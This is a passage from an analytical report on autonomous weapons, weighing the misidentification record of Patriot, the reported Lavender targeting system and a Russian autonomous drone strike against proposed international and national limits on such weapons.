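The same attack also shows the value of human judgement. The helicopter pilots saw people in bright clothing run from the vehicles, knew that Afghan women often dressed that way, and stopped firing. Software could learn that cue only if its developers thought to include it. Local knowledge is even harder to supply in advance. In February 2010, an American sniper shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside the sniper team then realised that he was a local farmer, and he might have lived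 if the snipers had asked them first.

One of the Patriot accidents of 2003 is a clearer case of a machine error that a person could have caught. The missile system classified a returning US Navy jet as a ballistic missile, although an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly. The operator had not been monitoring that information and ordered the launchers into operating mode. The system fired seconds later and killed the pilot.

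Kabul and Minab support neither side so clearly, because in both cases the target was misidentified before the attack began. An autonomous weapon programmed to destroy a white Corolla that had visited the compound would have attacked Ahmadi too, perhaps hours earlier. A missile given the Minab coordinates could reach the school without recognition software. On-board software that recognised a playground might have prevented the strike if the designers had allowed camera data to override the target list.

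### What the records leave out

Military investigators can count only the mistakes they learn of. Khan found that they had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two of the cases in the Pentagon's files, and that they regularly dismissed reports because brief video showed no bodies in the rubble. Lewis and a colleague warned in 2018 that reports from a war with few troops on the ground would probably undercount misidentifications. A drone crew that has mistaken a farmer for a fighter will record a dead fighter unless somebody corrects the mistake. For three weeks in 2021, American officials maintained that the Kabul strike had killed a member of Islamic State, even though analysts had concluded within three hours that it had killed at least three children.

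The record also omits most good decisions. A soldier who looks again and lowers his rifle seldom causes an investigation, so the files contain many failures of human judgement and few successes. Comparing these files with a machine's results on a complete test set would make soldiers look worse than they are. Undercounting has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Both sides also have reasons to misreport disguise. An army that has killed people in civilian clothes or men who were surrendering can defend itself by accusing the enemy of perfidy, and the enemy has reason to deny it. Each side also chooses which videos to publish. The footage from Jenin is more reliable because a hospital's cameras recorded it, while most drone footage from Ukraine comes from one of the two armies. If developers used such footage to train software to recognise disguised soldiers, the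 army that attacked the people in it would also have supplied the labels.

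## What automated targeting systems have done in use

Automated systems already used in war give more direct evidence of how a machine would perform than records of soldiers' mistakes do. However, none of the well-documented systems has attacked people without a human decision. The American Patriot air-defence system can fire by itself, but at missiles and aircraft. Israel's Lavender reportedly marked people as targets, but officers approved the attacks. A Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seems to have chosen its own target, but that target was probably a propane tank.

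### Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its software classifies each object on the radar mainly by how fast, how high and in what direction it is flying. The battery also sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the software launches unless the crew stops it, which makes Patriot an autonomous weapon under live supervision. Armies want this mode because an incoming ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds to act.

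During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed it was coming for them and fired, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered many types from around the world instead of the threat Iraq posed. The crew's training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

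Paul Scharre's *Army of None* explains that the battery that mistook the US Navy's F/A-18 for a ballistic missile on 2 April was in automatic mode. When the crew readied the launchers, apparently only to prepare for a launch, the system fired automatically. Fox News reports a third error, in which a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter and its pilot bombed the radar in response.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a secret report and published a summary. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, Patriot engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and it appears to have shot down all of them. In an often-quoted comparison from the board's summary, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or roughly 4,600 for each of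 these missiles.

Patriot wrongly shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, a false-positive rate of about 0.005 per cent per flight. That is a twentieth of the 0.1 per cent assumed for the improved software in the city of 100,000 people. Yet if Patriot also destroyed nine missiles, its precision, the share of its targets that were missiles, was only 82 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, it would have had to be about 41,000 times as likely to attack a given missile as a given friendly aircraft.

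The false-positive rate is a rough estimate. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others may have passed several. Because the estimate rests on only two errors, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 6,000 flights to 1 in 170,000. The estimate also counts only launches, so it leaves out any aircraft that the software misclassified but the crew did not attack.

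SpaceNews reported that the science board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. Automatic firing makes most sense under heavy missile attack, when a delay may let a missile through. In Iraq, missiles were rare and friendly aircraft were common, so automatic firing brought less benefit and more danger. An operator who knew how few missiles there were compared with friendly aircraft had good reason to doubt any single alarm.

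But an operator who doubts what the radar shows can do little without another way to check it. The crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, and the aircraft had not answered their signal. The board also blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors. It called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Engineers can correct shared software in every weapon at once, but this helps only if an army acts on the faults it knows about.

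Defenders of autonomous weapons can also cite Patriot. The board called it a "substantial success", and the nine missiles might have killed far more than three people. No soldier could have aimed at a ballistic missile by hand, so the practical choice was how closely to supervise the system.

### How Lavender reportedly worked

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza told him that Lavender was a decision-support system used to look for members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members.

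Engineers gave Lavender data about known members, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. The report doesn't list all of Lavender's inputs, but it cites a book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit that describes a similar system. The book's examples of suspicious signs include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

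Officers set the score above which the army would treat someone as a militant. The sources said this threshold kept changing, and Abraham gives no figure for it. When officers lowered the threshold, Lavender began to mark police and civil defence workers. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, because the armed groups had no women. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks.

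### What the 90 per cent measures

The staff checked only people whom Lavender had marked, so the 90 per cent figure is its precision. If that figure applied to the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not members. Nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, so it is not known how many non-members were killed.

Lavender's accuracy over the whole population would have been much higher. The table assumes that it scored all 2.3 million residents and that 40,000 of them belonged to the armed groups.

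| | Marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the armed groups | 33,300 | 6,700 |
| Everyone else | 3,700 | 2,256,300 |

On these assumptions, Lavender classified 99.5 per cent of people correctly and had a specificity of 99.8 per cent. An army could truthfully report either figure even though one in ten people on Lavender's list did not belong there.

If the staff checked 300 people and found 270 members, the true precision could plausibly have been between 86 and 93 per cent, which would put about 2,600 to 5,100 non-members on the list. This assumes that they drew the sample at random from the list at its longest. If officers lowered the threshold after the check, the people they added had lower scores, and a larger share of them were probably civilians.

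### Errors in the label

As with SKYNET, a check of this kind is only as reliable as the labels people assigned. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data scientists, said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when they trained Lavender. The training examples included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on such examples would tend to give high scores to people who communicated as these employees did, such as civil defence workers.

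Even if Lavender had reproduced the engineers' labels perfectly, it would still have marked everyone who fitted the loose definition. Another officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong but has left, should count as a member. Under the usual legal test, that depends on whether the person's continuing job is to fight, which call records may not show.

If the staff who checked the sample also used the loose definition, and one in five of the members they confirmed had no fighting role, then 6,660 of the 33,300 names counted as correct on the full list would belong to people whom the usual legal test protects. Together with the 3,700 people who were not members, they would make up 28 per cent of the list, so Lavender's precision in finding lawful targets would be 72 per cent.

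Another error comes from assuming that a phone stays with the same person. Lavender scored people partly on how they communicated, but Gazans constantly changed phones during the war and gave them to friends or relatives. One intelligence officer said that no automatic method could match numbers to people fully reliably. According to the sources, the software also marked people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

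If Lavender correctly marked a fighter and he then gave his phone to his brother, an army tracking the phone could kill the brother. If 5 per cent of the 33,300 members in the table passed on their phones this way, the army would be tracking 1,665 wrong people, and the original check would not count any of them as errors. Confirming that the target was a man would not protect the brother, though it might protect a wife who had her husband's phone.

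### The army's denial and the deaths of bystanders

The Israeli military rejects this account. Hindustan Times reports that the military told the Guardian it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), the military also says that human analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

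Both sides say that people approved the attacks. They disagree about whether analysts examined each case independently, which nobody could do in 20 seconds. Abraham also reports that in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an Israeli officer described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders by their resemblance to known ones, and said that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes it harder to believe that the military had no such system, but it does not confirm the error rate or the short reviews. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the database, the sample and a record of which names led to strikes.

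Strikes can also kill civilians whom nobody had marked as targets, even when the target is identified correctly. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army was prepared to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant, and that it often bombed these militants at home because they were easier to find there. The military says it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If the sources are right, most of the civilians who died in these attacks may have been relatives and neighbours of correctly identified militants.

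Suppose an army carries out 100 such strikes. In ten of them it kills a civilian it has mistaken for a militant, and every strike also kills five bystanders, so 510 civilians die. Perfect identification would cancel the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 people, but the other 450 would still die. Whether those deaths are justified is a question of proportionality.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

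The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was a version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing model. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists think an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. They think that as it approached, its software searched the camera's images for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. The table separates what the investigators reported from what they inferred.

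| Reported finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none in the group of about six sent radio signals | Nobody was steering them | Whether they chose targets or flew to a fixed point |
| They carried cameras and small Nvidia computers | They could analyse images in flight | Whether they used the images to select targets or only to navigate |
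| The memory held images of the terrain | They could find their way without satellite navigation | How they selected a target |
| The code listed the kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | They could select a target by themselves | Which object, if any, the software selected on 6 July |

The missing antennas alone would not have proved much, because a drone can also follow a route programmed in advance, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The code is the strongest evidence, but accounts differ about where it came from. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said they read it from the drone that struck the city. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that the computers came from the wreckage of other drones. The Times reporters saw two drones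 that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people. If the code came from another drone, the case depends on how similar that drone was to the one that killed people.

Other evidence makes the account plausible. Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's government, said that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a related drone, the V2U, that appears to select its own targets. That assessment draws on Ukrainian analysis too, so it isn't fully independent.

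Articles published in October 2026 still rely on the August investigation, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, but Rzeczpospolita reports that she added "if the findings hold up".

The drone's presumed target was an object, and the software may have recognised it correctly. According to The Insider, the drone missed because it failed to steer around a building near the petrol station. A pilot with a video link might have seen the people sheltering by the building and turned away, but he might also have crashed, or not cared. Without a radio link, nobody could call off the attack in its last seconds.

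A propane tank is not a military objective by nature, and a petrol station is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action, for instance by fuelling army vehicles, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A camera cannot show who buys the fuel, so software that recognised propane tanks perfectly could still attack a station that served only residents.

Beskrestnov told Gwara Media (2026) that an operator can give such a drone an even looser instruction, to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees that matches a given description. If one warehouse in 20 on that route held ammunition and they all looked alike from the air, a drone that recognized warehouses perfectly would still attack a civilian one 19 times out of 20.

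The number of such attacks may soon matter more than the details of this one. Beskrestnov claimed in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. If Russia put the software on one in a hundred of them, that would be 300 autonomous drones a month, not counting those that got through. The computer retails from $249, so cost is unlikely to prevent this. According to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks.

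### How far the evidence carries over to attacks on people

| | Patriot | Lavender | Zaporizhzhia drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software classified | Aircraft and missiles on a radar | People, from surveillance records | Objects in a camera image |
| Who made the final decision | The crew or the software, depending on the mode | An officer | Probably the software |
| Known classification errors | Two friendly aircraft shot down and one wrongly tracked | Reportedly 10 per cent of a sample | None established |
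| Main evidence | Official inquiries | Six anonymous officers, whose account the army disputes | Wreckage and Ukrainian specialists |

Patriot's record is the firmest evidence for the base-rate objection, because official inquiries established the errors and the other figures are counts of flights and missiles. Its task was also easier in some ways than finding combatants among civilians. A ballistic missile moves very differently from a jet, and the pilots wanted the battery to recognise them, whereas a combatant in civilian clothes tries to avoid recognition. However, the system is more than 20 years older than today's recognition software, so its error rate does not predict a modern weapon's.

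If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, an autonomous weapon that attacked everyone on the same list would have made nearly the same identification errors, because human review removed so few of them. Supporters of autonomous weapons could reply that a small drone might still have killed fewer people than the bombs did. If the drone had to match the target's face before firing, it could have spared a brother who was carrying the target's phone, and a small charge might have spared the family in the next room. The drone would still have needed a reliable photograph and a correct list.

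If the Ukrainian findings about the strike in Zaporizhzhia are right, Russian commanders sent an autonomous weapon to a petrol station in a city, 14 kilometres from the front. That would be evidence against the claim that commanders would use such weapons only where there are no civilians. The strike provides little evidence about how accurately software can classify targets.

Such a drone could be turned against people without a new kind of software. Beskrestnov says the Russian drones usually run YOLOv5, a public detection program whose standard version already recognises people but cannot tell which of them are soldiers.

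## Conditions proposed for permitting fully autonomous weapons

Law and policy, more than a lack of software, keep armies from sending drones to attack people without human approval. The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans such attacks. The United States and Russia say the existing law of war is enough. Other proposals would permit autonomous weapons under conditions, such as a minimum accuracy or limits on where they operate. Most of these conditions would reduce recognition errors, but few deal with disguise, and most would be hard for outsiders to verify.

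### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, and within limits on area, duration and scale. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time. The ICRC's joint appeal with the United Nations in August 2026 also did not call for a complete ban, according to AP's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

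The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or has a target profile that represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. A drone that searches for tanks would remain lawful, even though a tank has people inside.

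The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded and surrendering soldiers. The earlier example of wounded soldiers at the front supports this. But the ICRC does not say how much risk would be acceptable, and soldiers with rifles also create some. Its other objections, which do not depend on accuracy, are that police might use the weapons outside war, where the law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals or armed groups might acquire them.

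Limiting targets to military objectives by nature addresses the problem that some objects change status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that learned to attack the bus while it carried soldiers could later kill civilians. A tank, by contrast, does not become a civilian object when soldiers leave it.

### What states agreed in September 2026

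The main forum for these proposals is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and adopted them at a session that formally ended on 4 September 2026. The text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the agreement.

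The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates the following week that the text's elements define the weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, and require control and human judgement to ensure that their use is lawful, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements also include measures to reduce risk, which require people to be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The ICRC welcomed the statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but regretted that the text mostly recalls general rules instead of giving developers and commanders specific guidance.

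Italy's delegate said that people can exercise control and human judgement directly or indirectly, so the phrase need not mean that a person sees the target. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, an officer could meet the requirement by choosing a target profile and an area before launch.

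In the same transcript, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that it distinguishes between choosing targets within a category and attacking a specific group that people have already identified. A drone programmed to attack anyone who looks like a fighter would therefore meet the definition. A drone sent against a particular formation that an officer had identified apparently would not, even if the software chose which soldier to hit.

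Earlier drafts were stricter. The table shows what happened to some of their provisions, based on the ICRC's working paper, delegates' statements and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Provision in earlier drafts | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Limit to military objectives by nature | Already missing from the draft of July 2026 |
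| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | The chair dropped it on 3 September |
| No use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Missing from the final text |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Missing from the final text |
| Legal review after a weapon is modified | Missing from the final text |
| Human authorisation of major changes to the mission or targets | Missing from the final text |
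| Ethical considerations | Missing from the final text |

The limit to military objectives by nature had thus gone before the final session began. The ICRC cites the December 2025 draft as still containing it, but the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses the looser phrase "military objects", which might cover a warehouse that an army happens to be using. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was dropped. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

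Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two countries also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. A rule that someone must approve every target before an attack would have banned fully autonomous weapons. The December draft instead called for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's target selection, and a commander could make that assessment before launch.

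### Why Russia and the United States rely on existing law

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He said the weapons could reduce the harm done in war, but offered no evidence for this. He also said that human control was important for keeping their use lawful and that each state should decide what form that control takes.

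The American delegate told the same meeting that states needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when to review modified weapons. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share how they carry out their obligations. In 2018 the United States had argued in these talks that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for instance by making weapons more precise or having them self-destruct after a set time. This resembles Arkin's argument that machines could break the law less often than soldiers.

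Existing law already covers some of the worst cases. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia served only residents, attacking it was unlawful, and a commander who ignored that rule might ignore a new one too. But the Red Cross's proposed rule could be easier to apply, because investigators would only have to show that an autonomous weapon had attacked a petrol station. Under existing law, they would have to establish what the commander knew about the station and whether destroying it offered a military advantage.

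### Two more years of talks

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Those negotiations could have started at the CCW's Review Conference in November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil and six other countries proposed a mandate to negotiate, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The consensus rule lets a single great power block a decision, as Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

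Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. The majority first gave up a binding protocol for an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of this happened behind closed doors, but AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) confirms the outcome.

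States now have until 2028 to develop an instrument. The expert group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, so a binding protocol remains possible. However, any member can block one.

### The American directive

The United States sets its own conditions in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

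Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions from an operator. Developers must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, such as attacks on the wrong target.

Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against missiles and similar attacks are exempt from this review. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review, but not the separate legal review, for urgent military need.

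The rule that systems be tested against adaptive opponents comes closest, of those described so far, to addressing disguise. But the directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require the department to publish results. Because it is a policy, the government can also change it without Congress. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the Washington Post reported that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, to be ready within 90 days. By the end of September the department had not published a new version.

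### Anthropic and the Department of War

Suppliers can also set conditions. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had contracts with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) that did not cover fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

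Amodei refused on 26 February 2026. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models) were not yet reliable enough to power them. He also wrote that the necessary guardrails did not exist and that the department had declined an offer of joint research on reliability. Better technology could therefore remove his objection.

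The statement includes no error rates and no threshold for sufficient reliability. It also concerns models like Claude, whereas a drone that selects its own target may use a small detector trained for that purpose. Even so, the company had a commercial reason to agree to the department's terms, which makes its doubts about its own product more credible.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes. These positions are compatible, but American law does not forbid such weapons, and the department could change its intentions more easily than a contract. According to Amodei, the department threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry,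 to make the company remove the safeguards.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The military did not stop using Claude at once. American forces used it to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, two days after Amodei's statement, according to a Washington Post report relayed by UNIAN. His two exceptions did not prevent this because they allowed decision support. A supplier's condition on full autonomy therefore does not limit how quickly people approve targets that its software proposes.

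### How the conditions compare

The table compares eight types of condition. Several overlap, and an army could adopt more than one.

| Condition | What it fixes | What it leaves | How outsiders could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | Poor software, if the limit is on false positives | Errors where civilians are numerous; disguised fighters | Independent tests on realistic images |
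| Fewer errors than soldiers | Machines worse than the people they replace | Harm from a larger number of attacks | Trials in which both judge the same cases |
| Only military objectives by nature | Judgements about who is a fighter | Civilian vehicles that look military; crews who surrender | Records of what weapons hit; software from wreckage |
| Only areas without civilians | Most false positives | Wounded and surrendering soldiers; residents who stay | Satellite images; interviews with residents |
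| Limits on time and number of attacks | Outdated intelligence; repetition of a shared fault | Errors within the limits | Mission logs |
| Human approval of each target | False targets that a person can recognise | Deference to the machine; disguise that also fools people | Decision times; test cases with known answers |
| Ability to abort | Errors that someone notices in time | Unnoticed errors; lost radio links | Demonstrations under jamming |
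| Tests against an adaptive opponent | Tricks that the testers think of | Tricks that they do not | Outside teams that try to fool the weapon |

Verification would need more openness than governments have accepted. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, and the American proposal relies on voluntary exchanges. Mission logs are useful only if an army keeps them honestly and lets outsiders read them.

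### Requirements for accuracy

A weapon could meet a requirement for high overall accuracy without identifying any fighters. In the village with 50 fighters and 1,000 civilians, a weapon that attacked nobody would be 95.2 per cent accurate. A limit on the false positive rate is more useful, but the number of civilians at risk still depends on how many are present.

A regulator could instead limit the expected number of civilians attacked on each mission. Suppose the limit were 0.1 and the weapon mistook 1 civilian in 1,000 for a combatant. A commander could then use it only where it would classify at most 100 civilians. Over 1,000 missions of that size, however, it would still attack 100 civilians on average, so the regulator would also need to limit the total.

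A weapon can meet a limit on false positives even when fighters disguise themselves as civilians, because it can spare everyone in civilian dress and let the disguised fighters escape. The danger to civilians comes when officers notice how many fighters are escaping and lower the threshold for identifying someone as a combatant, so whoever sets the limit must also control that threshold.

Requiring a machine to outperform soldiers avoids having to choose an acceptable error rate, but someone still has to measure how often each makes mistakes. If soldiers wrongly flagged 1 per cent of civilians and the machine 0.5 per cent, a trial would need about 4,700 independent judgements of civilians from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result would also apply only to conditions similar to those of the trial. A machine might do better than soldiers who watch video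 from a trench but worse than soldiers at a checkpoint.

### Limits on targets, places and time

Restricting weapons to objectives that are military by nature removes the hardest judgement, which is whether a person is a fighter. The restriction would also have ruled out the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target and prohibited the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which drones attacked whatever they detected.

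Limiting autonomous weapons to targets such as tanks does not remove the base-rate problem. Suppose a road carries five tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, and the software recognises every tank but mistakes 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. It would flag five tanks and, on average, two civilian vehicles. The real error rate might be much lower, because tanks are easier to recognise than fighters, but the rule works best where there is little civilian traffic.

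A tank is hard to disguise as a family car from every angle, but an army can move its soldiers in ordinary vans. A van carrying troops is a lawful target because of how the army uses it, so it falls outside the Red Cross's category and an autonomous weapon would have to spare it. Soldiers could still use this disguise to escape attack, but it would not lead the weapon to attack other vans.

Allowing autonomous weapons only in areas without civilians has the opposite weakness. If an area has no civilians, civilian dress does not protect a fighter, because the weapon does not need to tell fighters from civilians. But disguise makes it harder to know whether any civilians remain. Officers who have heard that enemy soldiers in a town wear civilian clothes, as in Pokrovsk, may assume that the last residents are soldiers too. An evacuation order does not solve this, because civilians who cannot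 or will not leave keep their legal protection.

The weapon must also stay inside the area. An enemy can send it off course by jamming or falsifying satellite navigation signals, but a short time limit restricts how far it can go. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone can stray 30 kilometres in half an hour but only 5 kilometres in five minutes. With a five-minute limit, such a drone launched from the front could not reach a city 14 kilometres away.

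A limit on the number of attacks, by contrast, restricts the damage even if the software is much worse than its tests suggested. In the earlier example of a hidden fault, fresh snow caused the software to flag 9,900 civilians in one day. If an army released 50 drones that could each attack once, and checked the results before releasing more, the drones could attack at most 50 of those civilians, though the explosions might kill others nearby. The limit works only if the army makes that check and someone is willing to report that the dead were civilians.

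### When jamming cuts the link

A weapon that needs human approval for each target is not fully autonomous. Human approval can also fail when officers defer to the software or have only seconds to decide, and its defenders have to explain how anyone could approve a target when the enemy has jammed the radio link.

Jamming is a serious problem in Ukraine, but an army can sometimes attack despite it without using fully autonomous weapons. With last-mile autonomy, an operator picks the target before the link fails. Both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag or break. A drone that loses its link before anyone has picked a target can turn back or land.

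If jamming cut off 60 of every 100 drones before their operators had chosen targets, and those drones had to turn back, the army would have to send two and a half times as many to make the same number of attacks. That may be acceptable for keeping a person in charge when the drones are cheap. It is less acceptable when the enemy is about to overrun a unit. Incoming missiles leave too little time for approval even with a perfect link, but they are military objectives by nature, and the Red Cross's proposal already allows autonomous weapons against them.

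The ability to abort depends on a link as well. An army could program the weapon to stand down whenever it stops receiving permission to continue, but an enemy could then disable it by jamming the link. If the weapon instead carried on without a link, jamming would not stop it, but nobody could abort its attack while the link was down. The December draft did not resolve this problem, because it asked for weapons that people could deactivate in time "and/or" that could destroy or disable themselves. A drone that disabled itself on a timer might have met that wording even if nobody could recall it.

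An abort button can prevent a mistaken strike only if the communications link works and someone notices the mistake. The team that watched Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul for eight hours could have decided not to fire, but it did not realise that it was following an aid worker. An abort button is most useful when new information arrives after launch, for example when children enter a courtyard.

### Tests against people who want to win

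Ordinary tests measure how often software is right on a fixed set of cases. In a test against an adaptive opponent, people have time to study the weapon and then try to defeat it, as the Marines did with the cardboard box. For a weapon that targets people, one group of testers should try to pass as civilians. Another should behave as civilians do in war, so that developers also see how their defences against disguise would affect real civilians.

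An average score can mislead when testers measure how well the software resists deception. Suppose they try 50 tricks, and the software detects 49 of them every time but never detects the last. Its average score is 98 per cent, but once the enemy learns which trick works, every fighter will use it and the software will fail every time. The worst result is therefore more informative than the average, at least if the trick is easy enough for fighters to use every day.

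Developers can correct a flaw that the testers find, as long as the sensor's data contain something that reveals the trick. When a fighter dressed as a farmer looks just like a farmer, the test can only show that the weapon cannot tell them apart. An army can then restrict the weapon to places or targets where it does not need to make that distinction. Testing also has to continue after the war begins, with new teams who know what the enemy has recently tried.

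### Opponents who ignore the limits

Governments worry that strict conditions would restrain only the states that obey them. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland decided to leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because Russia, which borders all five, had never joined it. The five countries might be just as unwilling to give up autonomous weapons if Russia were using such weapons against them. At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate said that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons.

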